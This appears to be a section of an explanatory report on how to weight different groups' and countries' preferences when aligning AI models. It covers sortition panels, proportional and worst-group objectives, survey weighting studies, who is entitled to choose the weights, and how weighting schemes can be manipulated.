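Sana and colleagues wanted PRISM's ratings to reflect American adults. They borrowed *sortition*, the selection of a representative panel by lottery, from citizens' assemblies. They set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, and let each share differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

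Many panels of 145 satisfy the quotas, so the LEXIMIN algorithm designs a lottery among them. It maximizes the lowest selection probability of any rater, then the second lowest, and so on. Each rater i then has a known probability π(i) of joining the panel.

The lottery leads to two training methods. The *hard panel* uses only the ratings of 145 people from a single draw. The *soft panel* uses everyone's ratings but weights each rater by π(i). If rater i supplies N(i) comparisons, and the loss measures the model's error on each one, then

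L(i) = (1/N(i)) × Σ loss(j), summed over rater i's comparisons j

soft-panel loss = Σ π(i) L(i) / Σ π(i), summed over all raters i

Dividing by N(i) stops prolific raters from counting more. The hard-panel loss is the simple mean of L(i) over the 145 members. Its average over all possible draws equals the soft-panel loss, because rater i is on the panel in a fraction π(i) of the draws.

When quotas follow the census, this lottery is a form of per-capita weighting. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of a pool of 1,000 raters, and the panel has 100 seats. The group's 100 raters compete for 20 seats, so each has a 20 per cent chance of selection. The other 900 compete for 80 seats, so each has an 8.9 per cent chance. Each rater in the group gets 2.25 times the weight of any other rater, and the group as a whole gets 20 per cent. A developer who preferred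 equal group weights could run the same lottery with equal quotas.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested the models against a 75-clause constitution based on the views of a representative sample of Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, which made 15,000 rankings. In the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the score is the number of the other four versions that a version beats in an average ranking:

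| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training on ratings | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The soft panel's lead over the unweighted version grew from 0.04 points in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest.

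Even the larger lead is small: the soft-panel version beat the unweighted one in 52 per cent of direct comparisons. Part of the difference may come from dividing by N(i), because the unweighted version apparently counted every comparison once. Testing a version that gave each rater equal weight, without the lottery, would have separated the effect of prolific raters from that of demographics.

The hard panel's bigger lead is difficult to attribute to representativeness, since the soft panel has the same target and ten times as much data. The 145 people in the single draw may have been unusually good raters. Training also differed, because all versions received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the hard panel's smaller one. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel version with 2,200 updates, so that its parameters changed about as much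 as the unweighted version's, and its lead over that version fell only from 0.53 to 0.50 points. But the retrained version still made about 12 passes through its data and used the same panel. Drawing several new panels would show how much of the lead was luck.

The test also judged models by an American standard after training some of them towards an American target. It suggests that weights can move a model slightly towards the population they describe. It can't show that American weights suit people elsewhere, and a constitution from another country might have ranked the versions differently. The panel was nominally American, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 took part from the United Kingdom. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise to keep the pool large. The compromise may matter because Wightman and colleagues found that, at least in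 Europe, country influences opinion separately from age, religion and education.

### Inferring the shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues propose a method that needs no demographic data. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer, estimate the size of each group from comparisons, and make the model give each answer roughly in proportion to the size of its group.

They require the method to satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

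- *Monotonicity*: if an answer rises in people's rankings, the model must not give it less often.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must favour it too.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each answer's share of the outputs must be at least a fraction α of the share of people who like it best. Perfect proportionality means α = 1.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite answer only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

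RLHF without regularisation satisfies the first two but violates the others. It can give a group no weight at all, and a group that misreports its preferences can sometimes make every output the one it favours.

Pairwise comparisons only set limits on how many people share each favourite option. Suppose 45 per cent of people rank the options for a tax as raise, keep, cut; 35 per cent as keep, cut, raise; and 20 per cent as cut, keep, raise. Pairwise comparisons would show that 55 per cent prefer keeping the tax to raising it, and 80 per cent prefer keeping it to cutting it. Anyone whose favourite is "keep" must be in both majorities, so at most 55 per cent can have it as their favourite.

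In general, the upper limit u(y) for answer y is the lowest share of people who prefer y in any of its comparisons. The model then gives each answer in proportion to its limit:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), where the sum runs over all answers z

| Answer | Favourite of (%) | Upper limit (%) | Share of outputs (%) | Share of outputs with β = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 45 | 45 | 37.5 | 23 |
| Keep | 35 | 55 | 45.8 | 76 |
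| Cut | 20 | 20 | 16.7 | 1 |

"Keep" gets more than its proportional share because it is an acceptable second choice for many people. The other two answers get 83 per cent of their proportional shares. If there are only two answers, the limits equal the true shares and the method is exactly proportional.

No method can recover the true shares from comparisons in every case. If half of the people rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in the opposite order, every comparison is tied and nobody's favourite is B. If half instead rank B above A above C and the others reverse that order, every comparison is still tied, but nobody's favourite is A. The data are identical, so any method has to treat the two populations alike. The formula gives each answer a third of the outputs, including the one that nobody likes best. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method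 based on comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, which for 20 answers means at most a tenth of a proportional share.

Their method also limits manipulation but does not prevent it. A group with a share w of the people cannot push its favourite above (w + 1)/2 of the outputs, so a fifth of the people could reach 60 per cent at most. The limit is usually lower in practice, but it is much looser than proportionality.

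Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. A *Condorcet winner* is an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, like "keep" in the example. A strict majoritarian would want the model to give that answer every time, but population-proportional alignment requires the model to sometimes give each answer that is someone's favourite. Kim and colleagues let the developer compromise by multiplying each u(y) by exp(β u(y)) before calculating the shares. As β rises, the model concentrates on the answer with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner when one exists. The last column of the table shows the effect of β = 10.

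A test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films found a trade-off between proportionality and win rate. RLHF's choice won 78 per cent of comparisons with a film picked at random, but it gave some films' fans nothing. With β = 0, the proportional method won 60 per cent and gave every film at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. Increasing β raised the win rate to 78 per cent but lowered this minimum to zero.

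The results were weaker when Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen language model on invented preferences among ten colours. Even with β = 0, the colour that fared worst got only 9 per cent of its proportional share. DPO did worse, giving some colours almost nothing. Kim and colleagues present the experiments as initial evidence and note that researchers still lack an accurate way to measure proportionality in language models.

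The method can at best reproduce the evaluators' opinions, so a developer who wants a target for a wider population would still have to weight the comparisons before calculating the limits.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues avoid fixed weights altogether in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They fit a separate reward model for each group, using patterns in the comparisons to sort people into groups. They then look for the language model whose lowest group score is as high as possible:

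maximise, over all models, the minimum over groups g of (average reward for g − penalty)

The penalty is the same as in ordinary RLHF. The formula doesn't include group size, so it treats a group of 10 million the same as one of 1.4 billion. This corresponds to the limit of inequality aversion discussed in the section on apportionment, where only the worst-off person counts.

The objective has a surprising consequence for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a group's reward is the chance that a random member agrees with a random output, and ignore the penalty. In the three-country example, if the model says yes with probability p, the rewards are

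largest: 0.7 − 0.4p

middle: 0.4 + 0.2p

smallest: 0.2 + 0.6p

At p = 0.5, all three equal 0.5. A higher p is worse for the largest country and a lower p is worse for the other two, so the best model answers yes half the time. The same holds whenever at least one group leans towards yes and another towards no, however slightly. A country of 10 million people in which 51 per cent say yes would move the model from "always no" to an even split, even if every other country strongly preferred no.

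The worst-group objective has an advantage over equal weights because splitting a group into identical parts doesn't change the minimum. A list with 28 copies of the largest country would produce the same model as a list with one. But the choice of groups still matters, because adding a single group with opposing opinions can change the model substantially.

The approach works best when groups want different things that a model can combine. In one experiment, a majority wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short, and a review can be both. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the method raised minority groups' win rates by more than 33 per cent over ordinary RLHF, without a loss for majorities. On a question such as whether to ban euthanasia, a model can agree more with one group only by agreeing less with another.

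### Weights for spending a labelling budget

A developer may also use weights to decide whose ratings to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from the common practice of letting an AI system predict most people's preferences and paying for human ratings only in some cases. The predictions are better for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide where human ratings would help most.

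Each person gets a score for how accurately the training data represent their preferences. A human rating removes the error in one prediction and raises the score. The developer buys the ratings that maximise a weighted total of the scores, adjusted for inequality aversion. A priority weight can favour a chosen group, and stronger inequality aversion directs more ratings to people whose preferences the data represent badly.

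Ding and colleagues prove that if a budget is large enough to meet a minimum average score for every group, there is a set of group weights for which an optimal allocation meets those minimums. This holds when each person belongs to exactly one group and the total includes no inequality aversion. Weighting everyone equally can fail to meet the same minimums.

Suppose two equally large groups each have 100 comparisons, and the budget covers 100 human ratings. The average prediction error is 0.25 in group A and 0.20 in group B. With equal weights, every rating goes to group A, because each one removes more error there. Group A's score becomes 1, while group B's stays at 0.80. If both groups need a score of at least 0.85, splitting the ratings evenly would be enough, since it gives them 0.875 and 0.90.

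If B's weight is 1.25 times A's, a rating is equally valuable in both groups, so the even division is tied for best. A slightly lower ratio sends all the ratings to A, and a slightly higher one sends them all to B. So although the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, those weights may allow other allocations as well as the right one. A developer might find it simpler to impose the minimum scores directly.

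The theorem also doesn't determine what the minimums should be. In the theorem, giving a group more weight makes the data about its preferences more accurate, whereas in the mixture formula it gives the group a larger share of the model's answers.

In experiments with synthetic people, a human-rating budget of 20 per cent recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the average benefit of having correct ratings for everything. The experimenters revealed existing labels instead of collecting new ones. Without inequality aversion, doubling the priority of a random tenth of the synthetic people directed more than a third of the ratings to them and raised their data-quality score by 9 to 10 percentage points.

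Much less of this effect remained after training. Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of priority and inequality aversion on two datasets, and the trained models' scores for the people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 percentage points between combinations. Choosing ratings with their method instead of at random raised scores by at least 0.37 percentage points. The differences between combinations may be small because a model applies what it learns from one person to others, so people benefit from ratings collected from someone else.

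### Population, equal and inverse weights compared

Wu and colleagues compared population, equal and inverse weights for demographic groups within a country. Their system always uses age and gender, and a language model selects further attributes from education, religion and ethnicity depending on the question. The system then writes several viewpoints for each group, predicts the answers each viewpoint would lead to, and averages those predictions within the group. It applies the weights only in the last step, when it combines the groups into a national estimate.

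The table gives the average distance between the estimates and real national survey results, where zero means identical answers. The health columns cover a subset of GlobalOpinionQA on health and the environment.

| Model | All questions: population | All: equal | All: inverse | Health: population | Health: equal | Health: inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 | 0.3275 | 0.3276 | 0.3275 |
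| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 | 0.2843 | 0.2808 | 0.2815 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 | 0.2588 | 0.2547 | 0.2553 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 | 0.2461 | 0.2386 | 0.2394 |

On the full set of questions, equal weights reduced the distance by between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent compared with population weights. The rest of the system affected the distance much more. An earlier method that averages the estimates of several community models had distances between 0.33 and 0.36. The advantage of equal weights depends on the measure. With a measure that accounts for the order of the answer options, Wu and colleagues found that population weights were slightly better for Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5 on the health questions.

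Equal and inverse weights gave nearly the same results because they are nearly the same weights. A group's inverse weight is proportional to one minus its population weight, which is close to one for every group when there are many groups. In a Belgian example with 29 groups, the largest group, Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education, has a population weight of 11.7 per cent, an equal weight of 3.4 per cent and an inverse weight of 3.2 per cent. The smallest group has almost no population weight and an inverse weight of 3.6 per cent. The experiment therefore did not test weights that strongly favour small groups.

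To explain why equal weights did better, Wu and colleagues checked whether groups with more population weight had larger errors. They found a weak association in most settings. On the health questions it was strongest in medium-resource countries, where the error was about 20 per cent larger for the third of groups with the most weight than for the third with the least. On the full set of questions, the largest such difference was 14 per cent, in low-resource countries, and the difference in high-resource countries was under 2 per cent. They offer the association as one explanation for the result, not as proof of its cause. They also measured each group's error against the opinion of the whole country, so a group whose opinions really differ from the country's would appear to have a large error even if the model described it perfectly.

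Another reason could be that equal weights cancel out more of the model's errors, if its errors about different groups are partly independent. In the Belgian example, the effective number of groups is 15.5 under population weights and 29 under equal weights.

The population weights are also approximate. Wu and colleagues multiply the national shares of each attribute, as though religion, age and education were unrelated. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 30 per cent are young and 20 per cent belong to the minority faith, so multiplying gives an estimate of 6 per cent who are both, while the true figure is 10 per cent.

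If the estimates for every group and the population shares were all correct, population weights would reproduce national opinion exactly, while equal weights would give the wrong figure whenever group size and opinion are correlated. In the Belgian case, equal weights would give people aged 65 and over 45 per cent of the weight instead of 24 per cent, because they make up 13 of the 29 groups. The small advantage of equal weights therefore comes from errors in the estimates or the population shares. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness.

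### Equal accuracy without equal weight

A model can describe some populations much better than others, whatever weight each has in the target. Jian and colleagues use *representational equality* to mean comparable accuracy across countries. They calculate a model's accuracy for each country and divide the standard deviation of these figures by their mean. Zero would mean the model is equally accurate for every country.

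Average accuracy among the nine models ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, where 1 means the predicted answers match the survey exactly. The inequality index ranged from 0.029 to 0.055. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model but had fairly high inequality, at 0.049. ChatGLM3-6B was the most even, and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, was the least even. All nine date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. A model that describes every country equally badly would get the lowest possible inequality index, so Jian and colleagues also report average accuracy.

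In the mixture formula, accuracy depends on P(y | g), the answers attributed to a group, and is separate from the group's weight, w(g), which is its share of the target. Suppose a model puts support in the smallest of the three example countries at 60 per cent when it is actually 80. This error lowers the per-capita target by only 0.1 percentage points but the equal-weighted target by 6.7. A developer who checks only the per-capita total would hardly notice the mistake, but anyone who asks the model what people in that country think would get a wrong answer.

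Even someone who rejects equal weights therefore has good reason to support equal accuracy. People in a small country have reason to want their views described correctly, and doing so takes no influence from anyone else. A developer can aim for similar accuracy in every country and still combine the countries by population. This may mean collecting as much data in Iceland as in India, as survey organisations often do, and applying the population weights afterwards.

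Extra weight can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so accuracy has to improve in other ways. In tests by Jian and colleagues, showing a model how the same demographic group had answered related survey questions raised both accuracy and equality more often than other changes to the prompt. Prompts in a country's own language generally improved accuracy, but the effect depended on the model. Further training on preference data didn't systematically improve accuracy or equality, although training on human ratings generally preserved accuracy better than training on ratings from an AI system.

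## Who is entitled to choose the weights?

Letting the people affected vote on the weights doesn't settle the question, because counting the votes also requires weights. Suppose people in the three countries of the running example choose between per-capita and equal weights, and everyone votes for the scheme that gives their own country more. People in the largest country vote for per-capita weights, which give it 80.5 per cent of the total instead of a third, and people in the other two vote for equal weights. Per-capita weighting then wins with 80.5 per cent of the vote if each person has one vote, but loses by two to one if each country has one vote.

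A prior vote on how to count that vote would have the same problem, and so would any vote before it. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule *self-stable* if a vote held under it would not replace it. In the example, per-capita and equal weights are both self-stable, so this criterion doesn't favor either. Square-root weights are not self-stable, because the largest country would still hold a majority and could replace them with per-capita weights.

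A unanimous vote would end the regress, because it has the same result under any weights. But weights sum to one, so one country's weight can rise only if another's falls. People who care only about their own country's influence will therefore never all prefer the same change.

### What "society's values" leaves undecided

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) explains that a developer who promises to follow society's values must first make three decisions: whose values count (*standing*), how to find out what each person values (*measurement*), and how to combine the results (*aggregation*). The developer can't settle these questions by appealing to society's values, because the answers determine what those values turn out to be. Baum cites Mahendra Prasad's term for this difficulty, the "democratic imposition problem," in which designers must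 impose some values to set up a process that is supposed to be legitimate.

Group weights are mainly a matter of aggregation, although a weight of zero takes away a group's standing. Baum considers several rules defensible, including one person, one vote and giving more weight to strongly held values. His account therefore doesn't favour any of the schemes in this report, but it means no developer can defend its weights by claiming merely to follow public opinion.

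Deciding whose opinions count still leaves open how to combine them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want the most powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they represent as a table with one row for every human being. The table includes people who have never used a model, but it doesn't include nations. They take no firm position on how to combine the rows, so a developer could still give more weight to the rows of people in small countries.

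Even one person, one vote doesn't determine the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule, which awards points by position, puts C first. A runoff that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices elects A. The *ranked-pairs* method, which here discards the narrowest of three majorities in a cycle, elects B. All three methods give every voter the same weight.

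Conitzer and colleagues point out that anonymity rules out weighted voting, but they wonder whether this democratic norm should apply to AI. Some evaluators may have more experience, and others may influence one another, so that their judgments are not independent. Experience might justify extra weight for a careful rater, but not for someone who happens to live in a small country. The concern about influence is the earlier argument from correlated errors, which applies only to questions of fact.

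One of their proposals would make the weights easier to see. Developers would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a simulated population that resembles the real one. The make-up of the simulated population would set each group's weight, and developers could change it without collecting new ratings.

### Four ways out of the regress

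Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than true ones. Google DeepMind (2020) describes three ways to look for fair principles: an overlap between existing moral beliefs, a veil of ignorance, and social choice.

People behind a veil of ignorance, like Harsanyi's observer, choose rules without knowing who they will be, so they can't favour their own country. Suppose one of them has to decide how often the model in the three-country example should say yes, and wants its answers to match whatever opinion she turns out to hold.

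| What she assumes or wants | Best share of yes answers |
|---|---|
| She has an equal chance of being any person | 0% |
| She has an equal chance of coming from each country, and then of being anyone in it | 100% |
| The worst-served country should do as well as possible | 50% |

She has a 36 per cent chance of favouring yes in the first case and 57 per cent in the second. The third case is the worst-group objective from the previous section. So whoever sets up the lottery has already chosen whether to give equal weight to people or to countries.

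Experiments can show how people reason behind a veil of ignorance, but not which veil is right. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had people choose an AI assistant for a harvesting game. Those who didn't know their position chose an assistant that helped the worst-placed player more often than those who did. The players were individuals, so the result doesn't show whether people would give small nations the same protection.

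A weaker kind of veil is easier to use. If a developer fixes the weights before seeing any survey results, it can't choose them for the answers they produce.

Governments could also agree on the weights by treaty. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the negotiators don't need to weigh one state's consent against another's. But this assumes that states are the right parties and that governments may speak for their people. Any government can also refuse to sign, whatever its population, so the procedure treats states equally even if the treaty adopts per-capita weights.

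The outcome would also depend on what happens if talks fail. A country that could run its own model, matched to its own public, would accept a shared model only if sharing had some advantage, such as lower costs. Conitzer and colleagues consider giving each country a separate model, and compare this to diners going to different restaurants because they can't agree on one. They warn that separate models could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. Separate national models would remove the need for weights between countries, but each country would still need weights within its own population.

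A citizens' assembly chosen by lot is a third option, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest using research on how to select representative assemblies. The organisers must first set each person's chance of selection. In a world assembly of 193 members, equal chances for everyone would give India about 34 seats on average, and Tuvalu one seat in roughly every 4,600 assemblies. Giving each UN member state one seat would weight countries equally instead. The organisers of the Global Assembly, which brought together 100 people around the 2021 UN climate talks, chose the members' locations by a lottery weighted by population.

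An assembly has an advantage over a simple vote because members hear one another's reasons and may decide against their own group's interest. If everyone had an equal chance of selection, almost two thirds of the members would come from the fifteen most populous countries, all of which lose influence under equal weights per country. If such an assembly still chose equal weights per country, its decision would carry more authority than the same decision by an assembly with one seat per country. But a small assembly's decision depends a good deal on who happens to be selected. If 55 per cent of the world's people favoured equal weights per person, about 18 per cent of 100-member assemblies would still lack a majority in favour.

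The remaining option is for the developer to decide and to justify its decision publicly. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that developers should align AI with principles that result from fair processes. In their view, it is not enough for an AI system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard gives enough weight to the need to justify the system's operation to the people it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse.

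This view assumes that developers owe reasons to everyone their models affect, including people who don't use them. It suggests testing weights by whether the developer could justify them to people who might object, though it doesn't supply a formula for choosing them. A developer who weights states equally needs a reason that someone in India could accept. Per-capita weights are easier to justify, even to an Icelander whose compatriots' views will almost never appear, because she has exactly as much influence as anyone else. That may not reassure her if she is worried about the future of Icelandic culture.

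*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that takes up Gabriel's approach, offers a more definite rule from the philosopher John Broome, that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If everyone's claim is equally strong, the combined claim of a country's people grows with their number, so countries should be weighted by population. Equal weights per country would be fair only if individuals' claims differed enormously in strength or nations had claims of their own.

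This option is weak because a developer has its own interests. Baum expects a system designed to maximise a company's shareholder value to be extensively biased. Public justification does little to prevent such bias if the company alone decides whether its reasons are good enough.

### Whom developers have consulted

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried in 2023 to let the public write the principles that developers use to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which produced a written list of such principles, called a *constitution*. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country's adult population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race, because the survey company didn't track it, and they excluded people unfamiliar with generative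 AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, such as rules against racist language, and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, offensive statements and requests that training on a constitution could not meet.

People outside the United States had no weight. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend defining the relevant public explicitly, so that nobody mistakes its values for universal ones.

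Within the American sample, the scoring rule was closer to equal-per-group weighting than to a headcount. Software sorted participants into two clusters according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues list 708 people in one cluster and 386 in the other, which adds up to more than the 1,002 they recruited. Each statement's score, its *group-aware consensus*, was the product of the two clusters' estimated rates of agreement:

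score = P(agree | first cluster) × P(agree | second cluster)

The formula doesn't include the clusters' sizes. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger cluster and 75 per cent of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86 per cent of both agree with another. The first has more support overall (88 per cent against 86) but a lower score (0.71 against 0.74). The constitution included statements with scores of about 0.723 or more, so it would have included only the second. When both clusters agree at the same rate, one more supporter in the smaller cluster raises the score 1.8 times as much as one more in the larger cluster, which is the ratio that equal group weights would give.

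*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because a statement needed the support of at least 72 per cent of each cluster to reach the threshold. But if everyone had voted on a statement, about 107 members of the smaller cluster, only a tenth of all participants, could have kept it out by not agreeing. The rule protected people who vote alike across many questions, so it did not help a religious or ethnic minority whose members were spread across both clusters.

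OpenAI's exercises were more international. It first ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a survey of "over 1,000 people worldwide". OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements. The summary of the results doesn't give any country weights. A sample of 1,000 people would include about 178 Indians and 42 Americans if it followed population, or about five people from each UN member if it treated countries equally. It could also consist mostly of people who were easy to recruit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

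The Collective Intelligence Project has also run the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys about AI that each reach roughly 1,000 people across dozens of countries. If a sample of that size followed population, an Icelander would take part in about one round in 20. A result that weighted countries equally would rely on only a handful of people from many of them. Anyone citing a global percentage from such a survey therefore needs to check how the organisers recruited people and weighted the answers.

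In the constitutional exercise, participants voted on principles, but the organisers had already chosen the population, the clustering method and the scoring rule. OpenAI decided which changes to make to its own document. Both companies ended the regress by making the final choices themselves, the fourth option above, so the quality of their public reasons matters a good deal.

### How the weights can be exploited

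Baum uses *manipulation* to mean any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. It can change who counts, what they value or how a system combines their views. In his most extreme example, someone kills everybody who disagrees with them, so an AI system that follows the values of living people follows only the killer's values. Some manipulation in this sense is harmless or good, such as teaching ethics or encouraging people to vote.

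Different weights make different kinds of manipulation worthwhile. The table assumes a worldwide target, a separate survey in each of 193 states, and either per-capita weights or equal weights for each state.

| Action | Effect under per-capita weights | Effect under equal weights per state |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a country in two | None | Nearly doubles its combined weight |
| Increasing a country's population | Raises its weight | None |
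| Turning everyone in Tuvalu from no to yes | Raises yes by 0.0001 points | Raises yes by 0.5 points |
| Falsifying every answer in the Indian survey | Changes the target by up to 17.8 points | Changes the target by up to 0.5 points |

If every country has equal weight, persuading the 9,362 people of Tuvalu has the same effect as persuading 43 million people under per-capita weights. An advertiser or a foreign government could afford to try that in Tuvalu. Per-capita weights make persuasion expensive everywhere, but they also make a few surveys very valuable targets for tampering. Carefully auditing the Indian and Chinese surveys would reduce that risk, while equal weights would require similar care with surveys in all 193 countries.

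People can also manipulate the population itself. Baum cites forced sterilisation and policies that encourage births in one part of a population, and notes that if AI systems ever had standing, someone could increase their number by copying software. Past violence already affects the count. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there, partly because of genocide and partly because of disease. Baum argues that counting only the living, with no allowance for this history, amounts to accepting that "might makes right". Equal weights per state would not correct this either, since these peoples have no states of their own. A developer who wanted to correct it would have to choose a weight for them directly.

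Fake accounts are a risk under both schemes. A voting procedure is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part several times under different names. Census-based weights limit the damage because a hundred fake Icelanders take influence from real Icelanders without increasing Iceland's total, whereas under raw counts of users or ratings they would increase it.

Changing the group weights doesn't stop people from exaggerating to pull an average towards their own view, but using the median instead of the average can. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

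Designers are the people best placed to manipulate the result. Baum describes how they could survey the ethically defensible options and choose whichever one gives the outcome they prefer. In the three-country example, a developer could justify weights that make the model say yes by appealing to the equality of nations, or weights that make it say no by appealing to the equality of persons. Baum compares the worst cases to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate.

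### Publishing the weights and comparing schemes

Publishing the weights makes this kind of selection easier to detect, especially if the developer does so before collecting opinions. The developer would also have to publish the reference population, the list of groups and the source of the data, since changing any of these can also change the target. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring subjects, and only 29 specified two more basic things, a form of pluralism and an empirically grounded reference population. Some of the other 41 had different aims, so the count overstates how often researchers neglect these details.

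Publishing the rule lets people see where manipulation would work best. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less incentive to misreport their preferences when they know less about the rule, but don't think developers can rely on secrecy, any more than computer security can. Publication lets people object to bad weights, but it doesn't make those weights fair, and people still need someone who is required to consider their objections.

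A developer can also report the target under several weighting schemes. In the example, this means publishing all four figures for support, from 36 to 57 per cent, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice. The developer still decides which schemes to report, but no weights could put support below 30 or above 80 per cent, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group figures. If the same answer led in every country, it would lead under any weights.

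The most cautious policy is to extend the double-majority test described earlier to every weighting scheme, so that the model gives a single answer only when all the schemes produce the same one. In the example, the leading answer changes with the scheme, so the model would explain both positions or tell the user that the answer depends on whether people or countries count equally.

Current models can leave the choice of aggregation rule to users if someone asks them to. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another was better for the less satisfied person. When the instructions didn't say who should choose between these rules, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users reserved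 that choice for themselves, the models almost never did so. Instead, they explained the result of each approach and asked which one to use. The experiment involved pairs of people, not nations, but it suggests that a model will usually choose the aggregation rule itself unless a developer or user tells it not to.

A model that samples its answers can still take sides when the schemes agree only in part. Every scheme in the example gives yes at least 36 per cent of the outputs and no at least 43 per cent. A developer could have the model answer yes in 36 conversations out of 100, answer no in 43, and present both positions in the other 21. Those 21 match the 21-point difference between the per-capita and equal-weighted targets, so the model takes sides only to the extent that the schemes agree.

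Holding back until the schemes agree can favour one side. If the question is whether a model should help someone write a satire of a religion, a model that declines in the meantime has in effect answered no. The schemes can also agree when people don't. Suppose support for the proposal were 30 per cent in the largest country, 40 in the middle one and 70 in the smallest. Overall support would be between 32 and 47 per cent under the four schemes, so "no" would lead under all of them, against the wishes of most people in the smallest country.

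### A fair procedure and a justified result

A fair vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but not necessarily to think it right. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel treats acceptability and rightness as separate requirements for AI systems that fall under norms of justice. Such systems must meet a standard of public justification, and must also support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

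In the American constitution exercise, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This is evidence that the public's principles produced a good result. But the result would have been the same if a few employees had written those principles, so it doesn't show that the 1,002 Americans were entitled to write them, or that the scoring rule weighted their opinions correctly.

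People can also follow a procedure perfectly and still get a terrible outcome, as in Baum's example of the murdered opponents. Judging that outcome requires a moral standard that doesn't come from counting opinions. Baum therefore suggests a hybrid, such as a system that mainly promotes welfare and follows society's combined values where doing so doesn't significantly reduce welfare.

Others doubt that any existing procedure can justify a model's answers on moral controversies. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI. They concluded that none of the three gives enough reason to believe such answers or enough political legitimacy to impose them, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary by their research group, MINT. If they are right, better weights alone won't entitle a model to tell people whether euthanasia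 is acceptable. Presenting the main positions is then safer, even when every weighting scheme favours the same position.

Human rights could serve as a minimum standard that no weighting may override. Google DeepMind notes that they have considerable international support and justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, although not everyone accepts them. Someone would still have to decide which rights to include and how to interpret them, so the question of who is entitled to decide would remain. But the more widely people agree on those rights, the less that decision depends on how anyone weights their opinions. The weights would then have to settle only questions with more than one acceptable answer.
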